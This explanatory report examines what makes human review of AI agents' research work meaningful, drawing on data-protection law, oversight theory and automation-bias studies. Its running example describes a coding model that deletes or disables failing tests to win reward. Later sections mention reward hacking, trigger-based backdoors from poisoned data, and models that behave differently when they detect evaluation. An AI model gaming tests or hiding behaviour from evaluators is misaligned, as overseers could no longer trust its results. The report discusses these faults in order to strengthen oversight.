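# What counts as meaningful human involvement in automated AI research

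## How AI agents do AI research, and where people come in

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do part or all of the work of developing AI systems, from choosing what to try to training the resulting model. Most of the systems that do this work are agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little or no prompting in between. For example, an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug, and it reads the code, edits some files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until it has a result to return. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its November 2026 *Technical primer* that agents at AI companies now write and run code, fix research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

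People also approve the work. An approval can follow an afternoon of checking or a glance at a summary, and both can leave the same record of a name and a time. A review is nominal, or rubber-stamping, if the person has not checked well enough to catch a serious fault. Knowing what the work consists of helps in telling a real review from a nominal one.

### One piece of work, from idea to memo

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, first using an enormous body of text and later by giving the model tasks and rewarding good answers. The reward is a score from a grader, which may be a short program or another model. Suppose a lab notices that its coding model, when told to make a failing test pass, sometimes deletes the test. The grader counted failing tests, so deleting one improved the score. The lab wants the next version not to do this.

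*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks. It is modeled on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. The AI research tasks fall into six categories, which the technology glossary Envisioning lists as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

The first step is to decide whether a fault is worth fixing now, ahead of everything else, and which remedy looks promising. An agent can list and rank remedies, and some evidence suggests that its ranking would be useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases beating human experts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a trial on 129 moments in real research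 sessions at the company where a researcher had taken a detour. The best version of Claude, Anthropic's model, as of April 2026 proposed a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of them, up from 51% for the best version five months earlier. But Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, and another copy of Claude did the judging, so the result doesn't show that models now choose better than researchers in general. The trial also covered only the next step in an investigation, a much smaller decision than what a lab should work on this quarter.

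In the design phase, somebody turns the idea into an experiment. Here the agent might propose two thousand practice tasks in which deleting a test is tempting, a new grader that withholds the reward whenever the test files have changed, and a comparison between two small models, one trained with each grader. Agents can already do this well, within limits. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly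 to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The rubric was an important contribution because whoever defines success decides what the agents will work towards.

The agent then writes the grader, generates the tasks and submits them together as a change, which is one unit of proposed work awaiting acceptance. In software, a change is usually a pull request, which shows the lines to be added and removed. Merging it means accepting it into the shared code. This change is also a training change, because it alters something that shapes a model, such as its data, reward, grader, training recipe or training environment. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, an AI system that looks for bugs and security flaws, reads proposed code changes before they can merge. A person may then read the code line by line, try to fool the grader, or run it on a few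 dozen old answers to see whether the scores make sense. The person may also approve the change without checking it.

Epoch AI includes three kinds of work in running experiments: watching training and evaluation runs in progress, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the models that serve the public up and stable. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring large training runs as particularly tricky and reliant on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. In March 2026, they found little data on how well AI systems help with it. Anthropic has since reported a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crash to a single obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. *The AI doomsday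 fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct. In this phase, a person may keep the power to stop a run, and a named person may have to approve the run before it starts.

Suppose the run finishes and test deletions have fallen almost to zero. The agent can plot the drop and search hundreds of runs for patterns, but interpreting the drop is harder. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to leave the test files alone and edit the settings that determine which tests run, which the new grader does not check. Both would produce the same graph. Anthropic counts knowing which results to trust among the things that people are still better at, and using that skill here requires a person to read about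 twenty of the model's answers.

Finally, the agent writes a memo, and somebody uses it to decide whether the new grader goes into the main training run. A transcript records the agent's instructions, actions and outputs, but a reviewer who reads only the memo has just the agent's own account of its work. Epoch AI raises the possibility that agents could make such memos unnecessary by passing results to one another in other ways. That would remove the only document in the cycle written for a person to read.

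### How much of the work is the agent's

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI systems automate it.

| Rating | Label | The AI system's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | None | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | Works as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
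| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task, end to end, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves outputs |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

The person is first required to review everything at level 2. By level 4 that requirement is gone, and the person approves outputs, which the wording doesn't require them to understand. The work of the engineer who spent an afternoon trying to fool the grader gets the same rating as the work of the engineer who pressed the button, because both supervised an agent that "leads".

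Epoch AI built the scale, which it calls quite subjective, to track how far automation has gone, so a label on it is not an assurance about oversight. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research work with only high-level supervision, but the figure doesn't show how good that supervision was.

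Two older phrases describe the person's role. A person is "in the loop" when the agent needs their approval before it can merge a change or start a run. A person is "on the loop" when the agent carries on while they watch, with the power to step in. The same engineer may be in the loop for the merge and on the loop for the training run that follows. Being in the loop is better for a step that nobody can undo, because someone on the loop may intervene too late. But an approver who approves everything without checking only adds delay, while someone on the loop who understands the run and watches the right graph may catch many problems.

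The volume of work that agents produce pushes people from checking each output to overseeing the process. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the pipelines.

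If every phase reached level 5, nobody would be in the loop or on it. This would be full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human intervention. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a workshop the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off. It also warned that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. People who organise review need not wait for the answer. As AISI observes, each generation of AI systems gains influence over its successor as the systems take on more of the work, and this happens well short of full automation.

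### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues use the idea of an "oversight gap" to describe how automation affects review. The gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They distinguish both amounts from oversight capacity, the expertise, staff time and tools a lab could use. A lab can have plenty of capacity and leave it unused, either to save money or through negligence.

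Suppose the people on a team can properly check ten changes a day, and their agents submit ten. Then better agents arrive and submit forty. If each change still needs a proper check, the team is now thirty short every day, even though people are checking as many as before. If they respond by skimming all forty, the number of approvals rises to forty, which will look like an improvement to anyone counting approvals. But the shortfall may well be worse than thirty, because the ten proper checks are no longer being done either.

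Automation can widen the gap in ways other than volume. Agents may make more errors than people do, because of their own limits, poisoned training data, or reward hacking, which is getting the score without doing the task (the deleted test is a small example). People may find those errors harder to notice than human ones, and may find the results themselves harder to follow, for instance if they use unfamiliar mathematics. Faster progress can raise the stakes of each decision, since the next model may be a larger jump than the last. A lab may also cut the researchers who would have done the checking, which could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people. The slowest mechanism that Chan and colleagues list may be the hardest to reverse. Even if a lab keeps all its reviewers, people who stop doing the work by hand lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need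 to find errors.

Other effects of automation make oversight easier. Agents take over routine work, which gives people more time to check, though Chan and colleagues concede that people may spend that time making models more capable, which creates more to oversee. Agents also leave far more extensive logs than human colleagues do, and a lab can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. More capable agents may also make fewer mistakes. Chan and colleagues compare the hopeful case to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to agents, because developers can skip reading the machine code only because compilers, the programs that produce it, rarely go wrong, and no agent has that kind of record yet.

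Automated review is the most concrete of the hopeful items. Anthropic studied past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the underlying bugs before they reached users. This would take little human time, but it would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs. Anthropic was also looking at mistakes its engineers had missed, so the figure may not carry over to the faults agents introduce. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for measuring whether the gap is growing at a given lab. Where a person has to read the work to review it, early signs point to a wider gap. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

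### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Testing before release is a weaker safeguard for a model than for ordinary software, because faults in a model are harder to remove. An engineer who finds a bad software change can reverse it. Training spreads the grader's influence across billions of weights, so to remove it the lab must either return to an earlier saved copy and repeat the training, or train further, which may hide the unwanted behavior instead of removing it.

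Release tests may also miss the fault. If the model in the example has learned to edit the test settings, a release test that looks for deleted files will not catch it. If the lab scores the release test with the same faulty grader, the model will pass because the grader still rewards the fault. Poisoned data can teach a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to find it. Test questions that leak into the training data inflate the scores. Chan and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so tests may understate how badly a model behaves in use. Someone who reads the grader's code during the build phase avoids these problems, because the code is the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

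Reviewers can approve two hundred changes during development that each look fine but combine into something nobody wanted. Only a test of the whole model has much chance of finding the problem. If both review and testing miss a fault, it can pass to the next model, because labs increasingly train models on data that other models generate.

### What human approval would have to involve

In March 2024 scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of things that AI systems should never do. The signatories included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system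 that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It expressly covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities, as well as programs that rewrite their own code. An agent that writes the grader for its own successor is therefore at least close to crossing this red line.

Read literally, the rule is easy to satisfy, because typing a request and clicking approve are enough. But the statement doesn't specify what the person approves. Hundreds of training changes may go into one model, and a person who signs off on the final run might never have seen them. If people approve each change separately, it's possible that nobody reviews the changes together. The word "assistance" has also come to mean less. At level 4 of Epoch AI's scale, a person's help with a task may consist of a high-level request and a few corrections.

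Two other passages in the statement suggest that its signatories wanted human approval to involve more than a click. One red line forbids AI systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how likely or able the systems are to cross the other lines. An approval that a system got by misleading the approver would therefore hardly count, and an approver who never looked is not much better informed than one who was misled. The statement also puts the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. For the grader in the example, a lab would have to show at least that the person who approved it knew what it rewarded and could have kept it out of the model.

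## The conditions a review must meet to count

Lawyers have spent years separating real human decisions from nominal ones, mostly in disputes about loans, benefits and jobs. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the broader question of what it takes for a person to control a machine. Hardly any of this work concerns agents that write graders, but it covers most of what a lab would need to check.

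### Data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. A bank could let software refuse loan applications, pay someone to click a button under each refusal, and argue that a human had made the decision.

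Under the official EU guidance on Article 22, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's output and has no actual influence on the result. To provide meaningful oversight, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how much a person contributed and at what stage. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

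In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the practices of SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the details secret, and it argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that the score was itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by describing the score as preparation for somebody else's decision. The applicant would also have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank generally doesn't have the information behind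 the score.

If a person in a lab sees only an automated reviewer's verdict and merges nearly everything it passes, the automated reviewer has in effect made the decision, and the person could not explain it to anyone. A high rate of agreement isn't enough to prove this, because the automated reviewer may be right most of the time. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was concerned about human reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The regulator added that reviewers need the authority to override the system and the confidence that nobody will penalize them for it.

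The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since put the idea into statute. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test fully in force since February 2026. The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined, although ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify. It sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An approval button always gives somebody that opportunity, even if nobody reads what they are approving. A lab whose only assurance is that a person can step in at any time would pass the intelligence services' test but might fail the general one.

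The regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), adds detail to the general test. A person should assess the decision at a point where they can still affect the outcome. They should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and regard for the data behind the decision. All this must happen for every decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organization should keep a record of what the person did. Designing the system does not count, because it happens long before any particular decision. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in August 2026 and that a statutory code will follow, which courts will have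 to take into account.

The point about design matters in a lab, where a researcher who wrote an agent's instructions may have shaped a thousand changes without reviewing any of them. The rule against spot checks is less suited to a lab. It makes sense where every affected person has a right to a proper decision, but that reason doesn't apply to software changes. A lab can reasonably review only a sample of its low-stakes changes, as long as it doesn't describe the rest as reviewed.

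An organization's own description of its process is weak evidence that humans are meaningfully involved. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as supporting human decisions, but the UK regulator's evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved.

### The EU AI Act and its research exemption

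Data protection law covers only decisions about people, so nobody can use it to demand a better review of a grader. The EU AI Act has a wider scope. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg summarizes the Act's requirements in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar. The overseer must be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context. The Act otherwise specifies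 little about technical design, and the developer has to work out which measures are appropriate.

Neither law was written for research inside a lab, and the AI Act expressly exempts much of it. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development work on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Work on a lab's next model will usually fit the second exclusion until release. The agent doing the work is a harder case, because a lab that also sells the agent to customers did not develop it solely for research.

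Even without the research exemption, Article 14 would not require anyone to review a training change. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those for biometrics, law enforcement and employment, and writing graders is not on the list. The legal definitions are still useful to a lab as a standard, but the lab would have to adopt them voluntarily.

### What it takes to control a machine

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential account of "meaningful human control" in 2018, prompted largely by the debate over autonomous weapons. Their account sets two conditions. Tracking requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of its situation. Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who designed or operates the system, understands what it can do, and recognizes their own moral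 responsibility for its effects.

If the model in the coding example can still cheat by editing the test settings, the new grader does not track the lab's reason for introducing it, no matter how many people approved it. Tracing fails if the approver never understood how the grader worked, because nobody was then in a position to answer for the result, even though the lab has the approver's name on file. Tracking is a demanding condition on the whole system, and one review can't secure it. But it suggests that following the right procedure isn't enough to make a review good.

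In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out a theory of what makes an overseer effective. As Langer and colleagues summarize it, the overseer needs causal power, meaning enough control over the system and its effects, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the relevant parts of the situation. The overseer also needs self-control, the ability to act on their own judgment, which an exhausted or intimidated reviewer may lack. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means they are actually trying to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions.

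*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, illustrates the last condition with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. The system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to a debt notice. Employees were supposed to validate the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to override them. But many processed the notices without proper review because management's targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

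Chan and colleagues use a similar definition of oversight, understanding plus informed control, but it separates understanding, which is a state, from control, which is an act. A researcher may understand a grader well and never act on that understanding.

### What the reviewer can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts review arrangements by how much the person can alter. It borrows the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a computer can solve. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the program is the AI system and the process around it, and the oracle is the person.

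A "real query" is a question whose answer can change the output. The person may also stop the program, but stopping doesn't count as an output. The number of real queries determines the type of arrangement. The last column of the table applies each type to a lab.

| Type | Real queries | Mathematical equivalent | What a reviewer of a grader might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | A total function: the program has an output for every input, whoever the person is | Accept the grader as it stands or reject it |
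| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and the answer becomes the output | A many-one reduction: the program hands the problem over once and adopts the answer | Choose among three versions of the grader |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | A Turing reduction: the program may ask repeatedly and keep computing in between | Question the agent, request a revision, test it and request another |

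Under Chiodo and colleagues' classification, an approve-or-reject decision is trivial monitoring, however long the reviewer spends on it. The label understates what such a reviewer can do. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a process may be crucial for safety, and a lab mostly wants its reviewers to stop bad training changes. The classification describes what people can alter but doesn't assess whether they use that power well.

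It is more useful for exposing arrangements that give a person less influence than they appear to. A person might be asked only questions that the machine could answer itself, or be asked for a genuine judgment that is then ignored. Chiodo and colleagues put the SCHUFA case in this group because, they say, the lender's staff considered nothing but the score. That goes further than the court's ruling, which was based on how strongly lenders drew on the score and did not examine what individual employees looked at.

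Chiodo and colleagues generally favor involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to notice a problem before the output is final. But they caution that many small exchanges can look like engagement while changing very little. They also note that as the person's influence grows, it gets harder to work out who caused a failure, a trade-off they call unavoidable. If a researcher and an agent revise a grader fifty times and the final version has a flaw, even a full log may not show whose contribution caused it. A lab can limit this problem by having someone who took no part in the revisions decide whether to approve the finished version. The origin of the flaw would still be unclear, but it would be clear who should have caught it.

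### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. According to Chiodo and colleagues' summary, he objects that these policies generally fail to fix the underlying flaws of controversial government algorithms, while making the algorithms look legitimate and protecting vendors and agencies from accountability. The same could happen in a lab whose agents keep submitting faulty training changes. Saying that a person reviews every change could make the arrangement sound acceptable and give the lab less reason to fix the agents.

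In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish objected that human operators serve as a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified them for about four seconds, and first warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, so she was partly to blame. But 0.2 seconds is roughly human reaction time, and investigators also found a poor safety culture at Uber. Only the operator was held criminally liable.

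Those who replied to these criticisms mostly accept them and try to design better oversight in response. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will be mistaken or biased. As EDPS describes the proposal, organizations would have to justify using a system and publish the results of testing its human oversight. Overseers would rotate, several people would decide together, and those affected could go to court. This answers a good part of Green's objection, since Green also wanted agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it. The proposal would be harder to apply inside a lab because courts and the public rarely see a training change, so the lab itself would have to provide most of the scrutiny.

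EDPS recommends that investigators look for root causes when assigning blame. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from UK asbestos cases, in which workers with a fatal cancer could not prove which employer's fibers had caused it. Judges held liable every employer that had materially increased the risk, in proportion to the worker's exposure, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. Blame for a bad training change could be shared similarly among the reviewer, the managers who set the workload and the team that built the agent.

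If a lab allows thirty seconds to review each change and then blames whoever approved a bad one, it has created what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A lab should hold reviewers responsible only if it gave them what they needed to do the job.

### Five conditions

The laws and theories together support a test with five conditions, though no single source sets it out in this form.

| Condition | What it requires | Main support |
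|---|---|---|
| Access | The reviewer sees the work and the evidence for it, not only the agent's summary | ICO on considering the relevant data; CJEU on lenders who lack the information behind a score; Sterz and colleagues on epistemic access |
| Understanding | The reviewer can explain, unaided, what the change does and how it could fail | ICO on training; Chan and colleagues; the tracing condition |
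| Time | The reviewer has long enough to check the change before it takes effect | EDPS on sufficient time for review; Chiodo and colleagues on reaction time |
| Authority | The reviewer can stop the change without penalty | The GDPR guidance; Data Protection Report; the AI Act; Sterz and colleagues on causal power |
| Effect | Bad changes do get stopped | EDPS on improving outcomes; Chan and colleagues on exercising control; the tracking condition |

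Sterz and colleagues' "epistemic access" covers both access and understanding, which are worth separating because they call for different remedies. If a reviewer lacks access, the lab can quickly grant permission to open the code and the transcripts. Fixing a lack of understanding requires training the reviewer or finding a different one.

Requiring reviewers to explain a change unaided is stricter than anything in the legal sources. Reviewers can use any tools while checking, including other agents. But if they can explain the change only by repeating an agent's answer, they have no independent way to notice that the answer is wrong. Comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, apply the same standard on a larger scale.

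Adequate time has the least legal support of these conditions. The UK guidance specifies when a review must happen but not how long it should take, and the AI Act's general duty to support overseers only implies that they need enough time. Time should still be a separate condition, because a lab can meet every other requirement on paper while sending each reviewer two hundred changes a day, too many to review properly.

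Reviewers with formal authority to override a result may be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override the result, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. To meet this condition, reviewers must therefore be able to override a result without penalty, and a missed target or an annoyed manager can be a penalty.

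The list omits fitting intentions, which Sterz and colleagues consider essential. An outsider can check whether a reviewer opened a file but can hardly check what the reviewer hoped to achieve. Intentions also depend heavily on incentives, as Robodebt suggests, and the no-penalty requirement covers some of those incentives. A reviewer who wanted a bad change to go through could still meet the first four conditions, and only the fifth would expose the problem.

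The conditions often fail together. Chiodo and colleagues describe the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, where the alarm system was a simple machine with a person in the loop. The alarm worked and a person responded to it, but the response had little effect. The message to the monitoring office read "fire" without an exact location, which was what the employee on duty most needed to know. He was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised. Checking the attic meant a six-minute climb for a guard, who went up the wrong staircase. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade, and could not reach him. More than thirty minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

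### Why the first four do not guarantee the fifth

Access, understanding, time and authority enable a reviewer to stop a bad change, but they don't ensure that the reviewer will. Just as a lab can leave its oversight capacity unused, a reviewer who has all four may still approve the change after reading only the summary. This is often because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

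A careful reviewer may also miss the fault, for instance if it appears only when several changes combine. Or the reviewer may find the fault and reject the change, but the agent then resubmits a slightly different version to a colleague, who approves it. This is a failure of the lab's process, since the reviewer did everything right.

Meeting the effect condition doesn't make the other four unnecessary either. A reviewer who rejected everything would stop the good changes along with the bad. If an automated reviewer caught every fault before a person looked, the model would be better, but the lab would have no evidence that the person contributed anything.

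Effect is also the hardest condition to judge from a single review, because a careless reviewer approves a sound change as reliably as a careful one does. To tell the two apart, a lab needs to look at many reviews, including some of changes it knows to be faulty. For a single review, the first four conditions are usually the best evidence available.

### One approval, done nominally and done properly

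Suppose an agent submits a change to the reward function for a coding model. The new function awards 1 point if all the tests that run pass and no test file has changed, and 0 points otherwise. In its summary, the agent correctly reports that the function gave 0 points to all 500 sample answers in which the model had deleted a test. But the model can still earn the point by switching off a failing test in the settings file, which the function doesn't check.

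In the nominal version of the review, the reviewer has thirty changes waiting at the end of the day. She reads the summary, finds it convincing and approves the change in about a minute. The lab starts the training run that evening.

In the proper version, the reviewer has set aside an hour. She reads the code and looks for a way a model could earn the point without fixing anything. She edits the settings file so that the failing test never runs, and the function still awards the point. She blocks the change, and her manager postpones the run. The agent adds a check on the settings file. The reviewer repeats her experiment and gets a score of 0. She then reads twenty of the model's answers to see whether their scores make sense, and approves the change.

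| Condition | Nominal review | Proper review |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Not met: she saw only the agent's summary | Met: she read the code and a sample of scored answers |
| Understanding | Not met: she could repeat the summary but not name a way to fool the function | Met: she found a way to fool it and could explain why it worked |
| Time | Not met: one minute, with thirty changes waiting | Met: an hour, before the run began |
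| Authority | Unclear: she could have rejected the change, but never tested whether the lab would accept a delay | Met: she blocked the change and the lab postponed the run |
| Effect | Not met: the faulty function went into training | Met for this fault: the function went into training only after the repair |

If the original function had been sound, both reviews would have ended in approval. The nominal review would still have failed the conditions of access, understanding and time, and the lab could have discovered this by asking the reviewer to name one way the function might go wrong.

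The outcome also depends on people other than the reviewer. Suppose she had found the flaw and blocked the change, but her manager had overruled her to start the run on schedule. The review would have met the conditions of access, understanding and time but failed those of authority and effect. If the lab kept no record of her objection, her name might still be the only one on the change.

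## Why reviewers approve what they have not checked

The reviewer who approved the faulty reward function in about a minute could have opened the code but didn't. Psychologists have studied lapses like hers since the 1990s, mostly in cockpits and hospitals. They give people a machine that is usually right, arrange for it to be wrong a few times, and count how often people notice the errors.

### The flight simulator experiments

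Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an automated reviewer passes a grader that has a loophole, so the human reviewer never looks for one. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, an agent recommends deleting a test as redundant, and the reviewer agrees without reading the test.

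Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a very simple simulated plane. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

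Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). The instruments on the same screen contradicted all six wrong instructions, but students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. So a reviewer may truthfully say she doesn't really trust the agent and still not check its work. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

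Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid also made its own failures much harder to catch, which Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took as a warning about modern cockpit design. The higher average is worth this if all the events matter equally, but not if the few failures include a flaw in the reward for a lab's next model.

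Another of Skitka's experiments helps explain the commission errors. Seventy students imagined flying a plane in which the computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Most went with whichever was more reliable, and they showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than weighing them and dismissing them. A choice on paper is much easier than one made while steering, but the result suggests that a lab should put contrary evidence directly in front of the reviewer, for example by showing the output of an independent test beside the agent's summary.

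### Experts make these errors too

Students in a simulator have little training and nothing at stake, but professional pilots make errors as well. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots who flew planes with computerized displays. When the pilots who made errors explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" seeing signs they had expected but that had not been there. Asking reviewers whether they checked something is therefore unreliable, even if they answer honestly.

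In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency. Automation bias also appeared in teams, and neither training nor instructions could prevent it.

In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published a systematic review of 74 studies, focused on healthcare. Decision aids usually improved performance. But when they pooled a handful of comparable studies, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice, a much smaller effect than Skitka found. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drug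 treatment in 10%.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported a particularly large effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and showed them a suggested rating for each image, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

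| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare the radiologists' accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right after a wrong suggestion. A lab that assigns its senior people to review can expect better results, but it can't rely on seniority alone to prevent wrong approvals.

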